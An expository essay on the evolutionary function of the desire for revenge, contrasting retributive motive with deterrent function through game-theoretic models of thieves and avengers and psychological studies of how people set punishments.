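# Revenge: the retributive motive and the deterrent function

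## What the avenger wants and why the desire exists

Revenge is harm that a person does to someone in return for an earlier harm. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) collects estimates that the desire for revenge is one of the causes of 10% to 20% of homicides worldwide. Western moralists have condemned revenge since the Stoics, and many twentieth-century social scientists considered it a sign of mental disorder. Many evolutionary theorists think instead that natural selection favoured the desire for revenge because others learned that it was risky to harm people who had it, and left them alone.

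In a hypothetical case, a thief from another valley steals two goats from a herder. The herder leaves his flock with his young son, follows the thief for nine days, beats him and walks home. The thief has already eaten the goats, and wolves have taken five more animals while the herder was away. The herder does not expect to meet the thief again, and he tells his wife that the trip was worth it.

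A herder who takes revenge on a thief will say that the man stole from him and that he wanted to see the thief hurt. A biologist can accept this explanation and still ask why humans want revenge at all, given what they can lose by taking it.

### Two meanings of "why"

Biologists separate these questions by distinguishing proximate from ultimate causes. A proximate cause, such as a hormone, a perception or a feeling, acts on the individual in the present. An ultimate cause lies in the history of the species, usually in the advantage that led natural selection to favour a trait. The zoologist Ernst Mayr brought the terms into wide use in 1961 with the example of a warbler that left New Hampshire one night in August. Shortening days and a sudden cold front triggered its departure, but warblers respond to such signals because a bird that lives on insects would starve in a New Hampshire winter.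 Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) write in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* that ultimate explanations concern why a behaviour exists, proximate ones concern how it works, and a proper understanding needs both.

The taste for sugar is a more familiar parallel. A child eats a sweet because it tastes good. The usual evolutionary explanation is that ancestors who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit and so got more energy. The child neither knows about energy nor wants it, and will be just as pleased with a sweetener that contains none. Where sweets are plentiful, the same taste may ruin her teeth. The parallel shows that a desire can have one object while its evolutionary explanation refers to something else, though it proves nothing about revenge.

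The herder's proximate motive is what he wants or feels as he acts. The motive may also have an ultimate function, meaning the effect on survival and reproduction that led selection to favour the trait. The actual effect of his act today is a separate matter that often gets mixed up with these. The thief may stay away for good or come back with his brothers, depending on the valley and its people as they are now, whatever happened to their ancestors. McCullough and colleagues give the example of people who behave aggressively towards a driver who has wronged them on the road and whom they will never meet again. Even if the desire behind that behaviour evolved to deter, acting on it deters nobody in this case.

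In *The Biological Roots of Punishment*, Hoffman and Goldsmith (2004) separate the question of why punishment seems so natural from the question of why governments have a right to punish. They warn against the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of taking whatever is natural to be good. They come close to committing it themselves when they offer the urge to punish as a normative explanation of the state's right, on the ground that punishing wrongdoers holds groups together. Holding groups together may be a good reason to have criminal courts, but the evolutionary origin of the urge adds nothing to that reason.

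Philosophers who argue directly about the morality of revenge do so without appealing to evolution. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, points out that an act of revenge may be just, at least in the sense that its victim has no grounds for complaint, and yet be generally agreed to be wrong. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that desert alone justifies punishment. If the thief deserved his beating, it is hard to explain why the herder was wrong to give it to him without appealing to consequences, such as what happens to a valley where everyone does the same.

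### Defining revenge by motive or by function

Most definitions of revenge refer to the avenger's aim. The social theorist Jon Elster (1990, quoted by McCullough and colleagues) defined it as an attempt, at some loss or risk to oneself, to make people suffer "because they have made one suffer". The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke (2000) called it "personal and non-instrumental", meaning that the avenger does not seek the suffering as a means to anything else. Both definitions describe what this report calls the retributive motive, the wish for a wrongdoer to suffer because of what he did, whatever the consequences.

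Philosophers disagree about how to define revenge. Rosebury contrasts Uniacke, who reserves the word "vengeance" for retaliation that appeals to a moral judgement, with Charles Barton, who holds that revenge logically requires such a judgement. Rosebury also rejects Robert Nozick's claim that revenge by definition involves pleasure in another's suffering. He argues that a woman whose child has been murdered may want only to end the murderer's existence, which she finds intolerable, and may take no pleasure in his pain or even be indifferent to it. He therefore defines revenge broadly, as a deliberate injury to someone, motivated by resentment of an injury which that person did to the avenger or to somebody whose injury the avenger resents. The herder's retaliation fits this definition whether he was cold or furious, and however badly he hurt the thief.

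The case of the bereaved mother helps test generalisations about what avengers want. Avengers so often want the offender to suffer that several authors include this desire in their definition of revenge. But some avengers want him gone, and others want him to admit something.

McCullough and colleagues think that definitions of this kind leave something unexplained. Even if people take revenge because they enjoy it, the enjoyment itself needs explaining. "Why should revenge produce pleasure?" they ask. An animal could feel nothing on injuring an enemy, or feel better for having run away, and it would lose less time and property than one that sought revenge. When a pleasure repeatedly leads people into danger, a biologist wants to know why it didn't die out. Perhaps it brought some compensating benefit, or perhaps it came along with another trait that did.

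They build their answer into their definition of revenge. For them, revenge is a targeted harm, or a targeted refusal of benefits, in response to an earlier harm or refusal. It must also come from a cognitive system that natural selection shaped to deter others from harming oneself or those in whom one has a genetic stake. Under this definition, a judge who sentences a thief does not take revenge, because he acts for an institution. Avoiding a thief to stay safe is not revenge either, though avoiding him to deny him something he values may be. The angry driver does take revenge, because on their account his anger comes from that system, even though it achieves nothing.

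Such a definition makes the claim that revenge evolved to deter true by definition. If the evolutionary hypothesis were false, it would follow that the herder never took revenge. Nor could anyone tell by watching him whether he had, since his behaviour doesn't show why the desire evolved. It is safer to identify revenge by its motive, as Elster and Rosebury do, and to treat as a hypothesis the claim that natural selection favoured the desire for revenge because it discouraged others from harming the avenger.

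### Retribution and two kinds of deterrence

Retribution is punishment inflicted because the offender deserves it. In Kant's example, which Rosebury recalls, a community about to dissolve itself must first execute the last murderer in its prisons so that he receives what his deeds are worth, even though the community will no longer exist to benefit. Hobbes held the opposite view, that revenge without regard to the example it sets or any future benefit has no purpose, because a purpose always lies in the future.

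Deterrence is the prevention of later offences through fear of the penalty. Specific deterrence works on the offender himself, and general deterrence works on other people who might do the same. McCullough and colleagues set out what specific deterrence requires. Suppose the thief gained two units from a theft and the herder lost one. A beating that sets the thief back more than two units wipes out his profit, but it deters him only if he expects the herder to do it again. So he must connect the beating with the theft, remember it, take it as a sign of how the herder usually behaves, and work out which other acts would bring the same response. General deterrence requires more, because the neighbours must hear of the beating, see that the theft they have in mind resembles the one that led to it, and believe that the herder is consistent.

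The word "deterrence" can therefore refer to a thought in the herder's head or to a fact about his ancestry. If he beats the thief in order to prevent the next theft, he has a deterrence motive. If he has the desire to beat thieves because that desire protected his forebears, the desire has a deterrent function. He can have the desire with that history and never once think of the next theft. This is how *["Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It"]* would read in plain terms: 

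the avenger acts for the pleasure that he expects from striking back, and deterrence explains why he is able to feel that pleasure. *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, a 2017 article on the psychology behind nuclear deterrence, contains an explicit warning against confusing the conscious goal, revenge, with the evolutionary function, deterrence. It also contains the stronger claim that retaliation deters best when people want it for its own sake, since a threat is easier to believe when the person who makes it would enjoy carrying it out.

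### What raises and lowers the desire

Retaliation does not pay equally well in all circumstances. If selection favoured the desire because it deterred, its strength should vary with the circumstances that made retaliation worthwhile, much as hunger varies with the time since the last meal. A calibrating cue is a feature of the situation that raises or lowers the desire in this way. The avenger need not know why it affects him. The main candidates are these:

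- **Future contact.** An offender whom the victim will meet again has further chances to harm him, and so more to learn from a punishment.
- **Witnesses.** People who saw the offence, or who will hear how the victim responded, may draw conclusions about how safe he is to rob.
- **Intent.** A deliberate harm is evidence of how the offender will behave in future, and an accident is much weaker evidence.
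- **The value of the relationship.** Retaliation against a brother or a trading partner may cost the victim more than the offence did.
- **Acknowledgment.** An offender who admits the wrong may already have changed his ways, which leaves less for a punishment to achieve.

On this account, intent matters because it reveals the offender's welfare tradeoff ratio, a term McCullough and colleagues take from earlier evolutionary psychologists for the weight a person gives to another's welfare against his own. Someone with a ratio of 1:2 towards his neighbour would do him up to two units of harm to gain one unit for himself. At a ratio of zero, he would do any amount of harm for the smallest gain. A man who burns down a barn to warm his hands reveals a great deal about his ratio, while one who knocks over a lamp by accident reveals nothing. Revenge, on this theory, raises the ratio, though the thief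 need not grow fonder of the herder, only more careful about acts the herder might discover. *Why Motive Matters*, a discussion of how people appraise criminals, extends the idea from intent to the offender's reasons. It argues that a bad motive matters because people infer from it how little the offender values his victim and, by extension, them.

Acknowledgment is harder to classify because it may also be part of what the avenger wants. Hobbes thought that revenge aims to make the adversary acknowledge that his own act has hurt him, and concluded that it cannot aim at his death, since the dead acknowledge nothing. The philosopher MacLachlan, in *Hello. My Name is Inigo Montoya*, describes revenge as a kind of forcible persuasion, in which the avenger tries to convince the target that he deserves what is happening to him and that the avenger has the authority to do it. Such an avenger would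 get little satisfaction if the offender put his injury down to bad luck. This motive is still compatible with a deterrent function, and perhaps fits it better than a bare wish for the offender to suffer, because an offender who does not know why he has been hurt cannot learn whom to leave alone.

### Why the avenger's reasons do not settle the question

People who take revenge seldom mention prevention, but revenge could still serve to deter. A trait can have a function that its owner does not have in mind. A child eats a sweet for its taste rather than its energy, and blood clots whether or not the person knows that clotting stops bleeding. Nor would talk of prevention show that revenge evolved to deter. A herder who talked only of preventing the next theft might have picked up the idea from a magistrate, so his words would be weak evidence of what selection favoured in his ancestors.

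People sometimes want revenge where deterrence is impossible, as on the motorway, but this does not refute the hypothesis either. McCullough and colleagues expect such cases. They suggest that the desire evolved in small groups whose members met repeatedly, so in a world of strangers it often arises where it no longer brings the benefit for which selection favoured it. They rightly hedge the point about ancestral groups with a "possible", because much of the argument depends on it.

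The appeal to misfires is also convenient. If revenge against a neighbour supports the deterrent function and revenge against a stranger counts as a misfire, neither could ever count against it. Theorists who propose other functions can make the same argument. McCullough and colleagues concede that defenders of the rival view, that people evolved to punish for the good of their group, can equally say that the urge misfires when there is no future cooperation to protect.

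Evidence that the desire for revenge does not respond to the circumstances on which deterrence depends would count against the deterrent hypothesis. McCullough and colleagues accept this standard, writing that a hypothesis about function loses support if the psychological system lacks the features that would serve that function. The hypothesis therefore needs evidence that the calibrating cues affect the desire in the right direction. It also needs some reason to believe that retaliation did avengers more good than harm, which is far from obvious, since their targets had the same desire and could strike back.

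Two kinds of evidence often offered for the deterrent function of revenge are weaker than they look. The first is that revenge is widespread. A 1992 survey cited by McCullough and colleagues found that, in a sample of 186 societies, 90% either practised blood feud or individual redress or had formally outlawed it in favour of courts. Counting the bans is reasonable, since people rarely forbid what nobody does, but the figure shows only that the desire for revenge is common, and a common desire could have any of several functions or none. The second is that chimpanzees and bonobos also retaliate. *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* argues that the tendency therefore probably goes back to an ancestor they shared with humans some five to seven million years ago. This evidence bears mainly on the evolutionary history of revenge, which Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour,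 treated as a separate question from a behaviour's survival value.

Even in the laboratory, where researchers control the payoffs, punishment could serve any of several functions. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, note that people who pay to punish a cheat may be trying to make him cooperate, even out the payoffs, or improve their own relative position. They had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six economic games designed to separate these possibilities, and the most common strategy was never to punish.

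## Why selection could favour a desire that ignores consequences

Someone who considers only the consequences of punishing will often find it sensible never to punish. The herder has already lost the goats when he sets out after the thief, and a beating will not bring them back. The chase takes nine days, and he may break an arm. If he will not meet the thief again and nobody else will hear of the beating, he would do better to stay with his flock, and a thief can work this out before stealing the goats.

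Economists call this the credibility problem. A threat does not deter anyone if the person making it would be better off not carrying it out when the time came. Thomas Schelling analysed the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and McCullough and colleagues cite him for the point that a nation that wants to deter an attack has to show that it would retaliate even in the final stage of a conflict. Two other economists later proposed that emotions solve the problem for individuals, Jack Hirshleifer in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Robert Frank in a 1988 book. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, point out that this theory uses rationality to explain the emotions, whereas scholars often use the emotions to explain irrational behaviour.

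### The taking game

A small game with invented numbers shows the problem and the proposed solution. A thief can steal from a victim or leave him alone. If the thief steals, he gains 4 and the victim loses 4. The victim can then accept the loss or retaliate. If he retaliates, he loses another 1 and the thief loses 6.

Game theorists solve such a game by starting from the last move. Suppose the victim is a calculator, who cares only about his own future losses. After the theft, his payoff is −4 if he does nothing and −5 if he retaliates, so he does nothing. The thief foresees this and takes the goats, because he gains 4 by stealing them and 0 by leaving them. Even if the calculator has sworn to hunt down anyone who robs him, the thief has no reason to believe the threat.

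Now suppose the victim is an avenger, who wants a thief to suffer badly enough to give up 1 for it, and the thief knows this. Stealing would bring the thief 4 − 6 = −2, so he leaves the avenger alone, and the avenger ends at 0. The avenger is 4 better off than the calculator, although he had the same options and would have made what looks like the worse choice after a theft. The desire does him the most good when, as here, he never has to act on it.

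On this view the desire for revenge is a commitment device, meaning something that makes a threat credible by ensuring that the person will carry it out even at a loss. A general who burns the bridge behind his army makes his threat to stand and fight believable because his soldiers can no longer retreat. The enemy can see the burning bridge, but a thief cannot see a desire for revenge and can respond to it only if something reveals it.

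Words alone should not deter anyone, since someone who weighs the consequences can make a threat as easily as someone who wants revenge. Yet people do heed threats. *Credible Threats* (2025), an economics working paper, presents a theory in which spoken threats act through beliefs and emotions, sometimes with dramatic effects where standard analysis predicts none. Such a theory takes people's emotions as given, so it does not explain why selection would have favoured them.

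### Being recognised

A desire for revenge is a handicap if nobody can recognise it. The thief takes the avenger for a calculator and robs him, and the avenger retaliates and ends at −5, whereas a calculator loses only the 4.

While avengers are rare, a thief will assume that any stranger is a calculator unless he has evidence to the contrary. Let *r* be the chance that a thief recognises an avenger. The avenger's average result is then −5(1 − *r*), which is better than the calculator's −4 only if *r* is greater than 1/5. In general, *r* must exceed the loss from retaliating divided by the combined loss from the theft and the retaliation. If the herder lost as much in the chase as in the theft, thieves would have to recognise him more than half the time.

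The figure of one in five assumes that no calculator ever passes for an avenger, though calculators have every reason to try. Suppose that one man in a hundred is an avenger, that every avenger has a fierce scowl, and that one calculator in fifty has learned to imitate it. Among 10,000 men there are 100 scowling avengers and 198 scowling calculators, so a scowling man is an avenger about one time in three. A thief who gains 4 by taking can expect to lose more than that to retaliation only if the chance of meeting an avenger is above two-thirds, so he robs the scowling man. The scowl would protect its wearer only if fewer than about one calculator in two hundred could imitate it.

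In *Negative reciprocity*, Friedman and Singh argue that among strangers, individual avengers lose out to imitators. They think signs of temper are too easy to copy, and members of different groups meet too sporadically for anyone to build a personal reputation.

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, proposers read a written threat from the responder while they watched a film clip of a face. When the responder demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more if the face was angry than if it was neutral. When he demanded an equal split, which people expect a responder to insist on anyway, the expression made no difference. This fits the theory well, since anger raised offers only where the threat was doubtful. But the experiment tested how people respond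 to an angry face, not whether someone who would not actually refuse the money can look just as angry, and the argument about imitation depends on that.

Past conduct is harder to fake than a scowl, because the avenger loses something each time he retaliates, but it is still imperfect evidence. McCullough and colleagues note that a person may be vengeful only now and then, so one act of revenge need not predict the next. If a herder's neighbours see him retaliate, and one of them later leaves his goats alone as a result, he has given up 1 and saved 4, so a calculator would retaliate too. Calculators and avengers will therefore behave alike in front of witnesses and differ only in private, where the avenger still retaliates and the calculator does not. Anyone who thinks that selection favoured the desire itself must explain why it didn't favour calculators who could tell when people were watching.

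### Letting preferences evolve

Economists study such questions with the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, people choose according to their preferences, but their material results determine how many descendants or imitators they have. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the approach formally in 1992. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995), Güth used it to ask why people retaliate when they can no longer prevent the damage. He found conditions in which mutants with an incentive to retaliate reproduce more successfully.

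In the taking game, suppose that retaliating gives a victim pleasure worth *b*. He will retaliate if *b* is greater than 1. The pleasure guides his choice but doesn't affect his reproductive success, which depends only on whether he ends at 0, −4 or −5. The approach makes the distinction between the avenger's motive and its function precise.

The results depend heavily on whether people can observe one another's preferences. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that when people cannot observe them, evolution can sustain only outcomes that are Nash equilibria of the material game, in which nobody could do materially better by changing only his own conduct. They confirmed this in a more general treatment with Eddie Dekel in 2007. The economist Larry Samuelson had already objected that models of this type need preferences to be observable but assume this when they should explain it.

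The effect of partly visible preferences is less settled. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, describes a result from the 2007 paper in which a signal that completely reveals the other person's preferences can upset an otherwise stable equilibrium, even if people receive it very rarely. He shows that this no longer holds if the signal is almost uninformative, however often people receive it. The scowl in the example above becomes a vague signal of this kind once enough calculators can imitate it. Avengers are also worse off than newcomers who behave like everyone else until they recognise a partner, because those newcomers lose nothing in the meantime, while an unrecognised avenger loses 1 each time a thief robs him.

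Avengers might survive without being recognisable if they were already common. Once more than two-thirds of potential victims would retaliate, a thief who cannot tell avengers from calculators does best to leave everyone alone. Both types then get a payoff of 0, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. But calculators benefit from this deterrence without ever retaliating themselves. If someone occasionally steals anyway, a calculator loses 4 and an avenger loses 5, so avengers slowly become less common.

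Friedman and Singh call this the viability problem and derive it from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Two cooperators get 1 each, two cheaters get 0 each, and a cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. The cheated player can then give up *ch* of his own payoff to inflict harm *h* on the cheater. This gives him satisfaction *ν* ln *h*, where *ν* measures his temperament, roughly how prone he is to anger. He increases the harm until another unit would take more from his payoff than it adds in satisfaction, which happens at *h* = *ν*/*c*, so he always gives up exactly *ν*.

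Take *c* = ½ and *ν* = 1. The cheat suffers harm of 2, which cancels his gain, and his victim ends at −2. Cooperation now spreads if more than two-thirds of the population already cooperate and dies out if fewer do. But if a share *s* of the population cooperates, a cooperator's average fitness is 2*s* − 1 − *ν*(1 − *s*), which falls as *ν* rises. When 90% cooperate, a cooperator with *ν* = 1 averages 0.7 and one with *ν* = 0 averages 0.8. Everybody benefits from the fear that angry people inspire in cheats, but only the angry lose fitness by punishing them, so selection should drive *ν* towards zero.

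The arithmetic changes if people live in small groups, because one person can then alter the odds that a thief faces. Suppose a thief cannot tell five households apart but knows how many of them would retaliate. If three would, his chance of meeting an avenger is 60% and he robs them all. If a fourth household turns vengeful, the chance rises to 80% and he robs none, so turning vengeful saves that household 4. The second household to turn vengeful would only have lost by it, because the thief would still have robbed all five.

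Florian Herold's *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* analyses much more generally groups that form at random and whose members meet anonymously. Herold finds that people willing to punish can survive among the purely self-interested even if nobody can observe preferences. Punishers either take over the whole population or disappear, whereas people who like to reward kindness persist only alongside selfish ones. This would explain why the desire for revenge is so widespread, but it also means that a population could have ended up without it.

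In Friedman and Singh's own solution, the reputation belongs to the group rather than the person. They imagine one of themselves on a train in India, where a stranger asks for his family name and village to place him. Such facts are harder to disguise than personal ones, and if the village is known for avenging insults, the stranger will be careful. The villagers therefore have a reason to press one another to avenge insults. They can do this at little loss to themselves, by avoiding a man who lets an insult pass or by thinking less of him when they allot land or arrange marriages.

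In the model, a man whose anger falls short of the group's norm by *x* loses *x*²/2*a*, where a smaller *a* means a stricter group. He loses almost nothing from a tiny shortfall, so everyone falls a little short. If he meets cheats with frequency *f*, his best level of anger is *a* × *f* below the norm. Groups whose norm demands somewhat more revenge than is good for them therefore get about the right amount, and Friedman and Singh argue that competition between groups will push norms to that point. This solution requires that outsiders judge each group's temper correctly on average and that gossip reach the people who matter. It also gives genes a smaller part than Frank's theory does, because people inherit the capacity for anger but learn from the group how much of it to use.

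### The arithmetic of feuds

The taking game stopped after one retaliation, which suits the avenger. But the thief took 4 and lost 6, so he may well feel that he is now the injured party. If he also wants revenge, and can retaliate by giving up the same amount as the avenger did, the game continues.

| What happens | Victim's total | Thief's total |
|---|---|---|
| The thief takes the goats | −4 | +4 |
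| The victim retaliates | −5 | −2 |
| The thief counterattacks | −11 | −3 |
| The victim retaliates again | −12 | −9 |

A victim who had put up with the theft would have lost 4, and a thief who had stayed at home would have lost nothing. Each man loses another 7 in every further exchange of blows. Part of the trouble is that, at every stage, a man loses only 1 by hurting an enemy who has just taken 6 from him.

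Feuds increase both the benefit of being recognised as an avenger and the harm of going unrecognised. A thief who knows that his victim is an avenger, and that he himself will retaliate, can expect to end at −9, so he has even more reason to rob someone else. But if every unrecognised avenger ends at −12, the desire for revenge benefits him only when −12(1 − *r*) is greater than −4, which requires thieves to recognise him more than two times in three. The earlier threshold of one in five applies only when thieves do not retaliate.

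Formal work on cooperation also suggests that selection can favour retaliation. In *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, Wolff let players strike back at those who had punished them, and the habit evolved without being built into the model. When he allowed for mutation, which keeps bringing back types that selection has removed, punishment could still raise the level of cooperation but could not keep everyone cooperating.

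If selection did favour a desire for revenge, it should also have favoured some way to end quarrels. McCullough and colleagues propose a companion system for forgiveness, which inhibits revenge and restores relationships worth more than the satisfaction of retaliating again.

### A rule that is cheaper than calculation

Unlike the commitment argument, another argument for the desire depends on the fact that nobody can calculate the consequences of revenge perfectly. To decide whether a beating will prevent the next theft, the herder would have to estimate whether the thief will return, who will hear of the beating and how they will interpret it, all while the trail was fresh.

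Suppose now that thieves may return. A victim loses 1 unit by retaliating, and in half of all cases this prevents a later theft of 4 units. Someone who never retaliates gains nothing. Someone who always retaliates gains 3 half the time and loses 1 half the time, an average gain of 1 per offence. Someone who retaliates only when it will work averages 1.5. Perfect judgement therefore adds only 0.5 per offence, and if the time or attention it takes outweighs that, always retaliating is better. Always retaliating also does as well as judging each case and getting a quarter of them wrong. But if retaliation prevents a theft in fewer than one case in four, always retaliating is worse than never retaliating.

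In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, Wiegman thinks that the urge for revenge began with a few simple rules, much as paper wasps build elaborate nests by following simple rules, without an inborn blueprint. He doubts that it began with the mechanism McCullough and colleagues describe, which must track each acquaintance's welfare tradeoff ratio and tell deliberate harm from accident. Wiegman thinks revenge is much older than the primates, which is unlikely if it requires sensitivity to others' intentions, because researchers have found that sensitivity in only a handful of species besides humans.

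Simplicity alone is a weaker explanation for such a desire than it seems. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people have an urge towards "moralistic aggression" against those who fail to return favours. According to Wiegman, Frank objected that in many situations tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other person's last move, is no more complicated and serves self-interest directly. Refusing to help a cheat leaves a person better off than helping him would, so it requires no anger. Friedman and Singh calculate that such policies are enough to sustain cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma whenever people give the next meeting more than half the weight of the present one. A desire to hurt people at a loss to oneself must therefore give its advantage in situations where meetings are rarer, or where the benefit of retaliating comes too late to motivate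 the victim.

Wiegman also explains how a desire that is useful because it saves thought can still depend on calibrating cues such as witnesses or future contact. He points out that imperfect signs of a distant benefit can trigger a motive without the benefit becoming the person's goal. Each extra cue makes the response more accurate but takes a little more thought, so one would expect the desire to follow a few obvious cues and miss many relevant facts.

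Learning from experience also takes less computation than working out consequences, but it would teach a victim in the taking game to stop retaliating, because each retaliation leaves him 1 worse off than if he had done nothing. The thief would learn to keep away only if the victim kept retaliating. In *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014) simulated agents that learn by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each action is. The agents reproduced according to the objective rewards they collected, but the subjective rewards they learned from could evolve. They typically evolved a liking for punishing thieves so strong that experience could not remove it. They also evolved a weak reluctance to steal, which they quickly unlearned when they met victims who did not punish. Human volunteers in an accompanying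 experiment behaved in a broadly similar way.

### What the models leave open

The victim need not be the stubborn one in this game. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment*, studied a similar contest between thieves and victims and found that it could also settle the other way round, with thieves who steal even when punished and victims who learn not to punish them. Flexibility lets each side adapt to different opponents, but it is a disadvantage to the side that gives in sooner. Selection therefore favours rigidity in whichever side would back down first if both were flexible.

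The payoffs matter just as much. If the thief lost 3 to retaliation instead of 6, he would gain 1 by robbing even a notorious avenger, who would lose 5 every time. Nobody knows how much thefts and beatings harmed people in the Pleistocene, or how often a thief could tell whom he was robbing. The models show that selection can favour a desire that ignores consequences, so the idea is coherent, but they don't show that this happened in human ancestors. The desire may also have begun for a different reason from the one that later preserved it, so Wiegman treats its origin as a separate question.

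The two arguments for the desire make different predictions about living people. If the desire is a commitment device, it must persist even when the avenger can see that retaliation is pointless, because a thief could otherwise count on him to give up. If it is a shortcut for calculation, it could safely fade in that situation, since someone who already knows the answer does not need the shortcut.

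## Judgment studies: which facts people use when they set a punishment

If the desire for revenge is a commitment device or a shortcut for calculation, people would want wrongdoers punished without working out what the punishment will achieve. Psychologists have tested this mostly by asking volunteers to sentence imaginary criminals.

Asking people why they punish reveals little about their motives. They tend to agree with every reason researchers list, and they are often wrong about what influenced their decisions. In surveys, supporters of the death penalty usually said that it deterred murder, but when Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross (1983) showed supporters evidence that it did not, those supporters' attitudes stayed the same. The sentence people choose does not reveal their motive either, since they could choose a year in prison to repay a crime or to frighten others. In *Why Do We Punish?*,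 Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) therefore varied the facts of a crime to see which changes altered the sentence.

### Changing the facts of a crime

Someone who punishes according to desert should care how serious the offence was and whether the offender had an excuse, while someone who punishes to deter others should care how often such offenders escape. If a theft brings the thief 4 units and the police catch half of thieves, a penalty must be greater than 8 units to deter. If they catch one in ten, it must be greater than 40. Someone who punishes to deter should also be more severe when the press will report the sentence, because more potential offenders will learn of it. Neither the detection rate nor the publicity affects what the thief deserves. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that low detection rates, more than the harm done, probably explain why eighteenth-century Britain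 hanged paupers for petty theft.

The researchers first checked that ordinary people understood which facts about a crime bear on desert and which bear on deterrence. They had 117 Princeton students sort nine facts as relevant to desert, to deterrence or to neither, and on average 72% of the answers agreed with the researchers' own classification.

In the first main study, 336 students each read a story about a deliberate crime. Some stories varied the crime, so that the offender either embezzled from his employer or illegally dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. Others varied the motive of an embezzler, who either passed the money to the company's underpaid overseas workers or spent it on gambling debts and a lavish life. To test deterrence, the researchers also varied either how difficult the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would receive. Making the offender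 more deserving of punishment raised the average sentence from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, or from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. Differences in what he deserved accounted for 26% of the variation in the students' answers. Changing the difficulty of detection or the publicity moved the average by only about a tenth of a point, which could easily be due to chance.

The students in the first study might not have noticed how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity was likely, so the second study used larger differences and tested whether its 329 students noticed them. They rated the difficulty of detecting the crime at 5.6 when the story called it hard to detect and 2.8 when it did not, and their ratings of likely publicity differed even more. They used neither fact in sentencing. The facts about desert now accounted for 39% of the variation in sentences,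 and the average sentence rose from three or four weeks to a year.

The researchers then asked 96 of these students to sentence the same offender twice more, once according to desert and once to deter. The average severity was 3.8 for the original sentence, 3.7 for desert and 4.8 for deterrence. The deterrence instructions explained that crimes which are hard to detect need harsher penalties, but the students raised the punishment whatever the detection rate. This suggests another explanation for the main result, since someone who equates deterrence with harshness would ignore detection rates even if he wanted only to deter. However, the students' original sentences were almost identical to their desert sentences, and they should have resembled the deterrence sentences if the students had been thinking this way from the start.

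### What people say and what they do

In the third study, 351 students read about a company that had discovered an embezzlement but had not yet identified the embezzler. They chose how much the company should spend on catching him and on preventing similar crimes, using scales where 4 meant the normal amount. They averaged 4.2 for catching him and 5.5 for prevention. After learning that the company had caught him, the students set his sentence. His reasons for embezzling accounted for 15% of the variation in sentences, and the difficulty of detecting the crime had no effect. The students even wanted more spent on prevention when he had taken the money for himself, but not when the crime was hard to detect.

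Carlsmith and colleagues report that the students said they strongly preferred deterrence but based their sentences only on desert. Their figures show a smaller gap between what the students said and how they sentenced. When asked directly how far they supported each philosophy, the students rated desert slightly higher than deterrence, at 5.4 against 4.7. They preferred prevention only in the spending question, and a company can prevent embezzlement without punishing anyone, by checking its accounts more often. Still, the students said that deterrence mattered to them and gave it no visible weight in the sentence.

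A further experiment, reported in a footnote, used a plainer cue. The researchers asked 138 students to sentence a man for dumping toxic waste, then told them how things had changed since the law was written ten years earlier. News that the harm from dumping had increased led 21% more students to raise the sentence than news that it was unchanged. News that the crime was becoming more common led only 5% more to raise it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

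Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people judge punishment differently when setting a law than when sentencing one offender. People may well want the law to punish insider trading more harshly if the crime is spreading and hard to detect, but they may find it unfair to punish one insider trader more for what others do. This would explain how the same person can vote for tougher laws to deter crime and still sentence an offender according to what he deserves. It would also mean that the experiments show how people treat an individual offender, not everything they want from punishment.

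### The offender's future

A prison sentence can prevent crime without deterring anyone, because the offender cannot commit crimes outside while he serves it. Criminologists call this incapacitation. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000) gave 54 students ten criminal cases that differed in seriousness and in how likely the offender was to commit a similar offence again. The students punished more serious offences more severely, but the likelihood of another offence did not affect the punishments they chose.

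A second study, with 83 students, included an offender whose violence was caused by a brain tumour. The students wanted to confine him to prevent further harm, not to give him a deserved punishment. So people can think about prevention when they have nobody to blame. The exception also fits the deterrent hypothesis, since such violence reveals little about how much a man values other people, and fear of revenge would hardly stop it.

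Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, studied which facts people look for before they set a sentence. According to Science News' *Why people punish*, he offered 42 people nine pieces of information about a crime and asked which would be most useful in deciding the sentence, and 97% chose one relevant to retribution, such as the criminal's intent. In another experiment, he gave participants information chosen at random. According to the British Psychological Society, students who received facts relevant to retribution tended to be more confident in their sentences than the others.

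People also ask about the future once they know how bad the crime was. Darley (2010), in *Citizens' Assignments of Punishments for Moral Transgressions*, notes that some of Carlsmith's volunteers went on to ask how dangerous the offender was, and that the answer slightly influenced their sentences. In *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, Rehren and Zisman (2022) had 342 adults in Britain request five facts, one at a time, about an offender whose crime could be anything from handling stolen property to murder. A fact scored 5 points if a participant requested it first, 4 if second and so on, for a total of 15 points per participant. Among participants who received no special instructions, facts about desert averaged 9.18 points, facts about whether the offender was dangerous 5.57, and facts about general deterrence, such as how common the crime was, 0.25.

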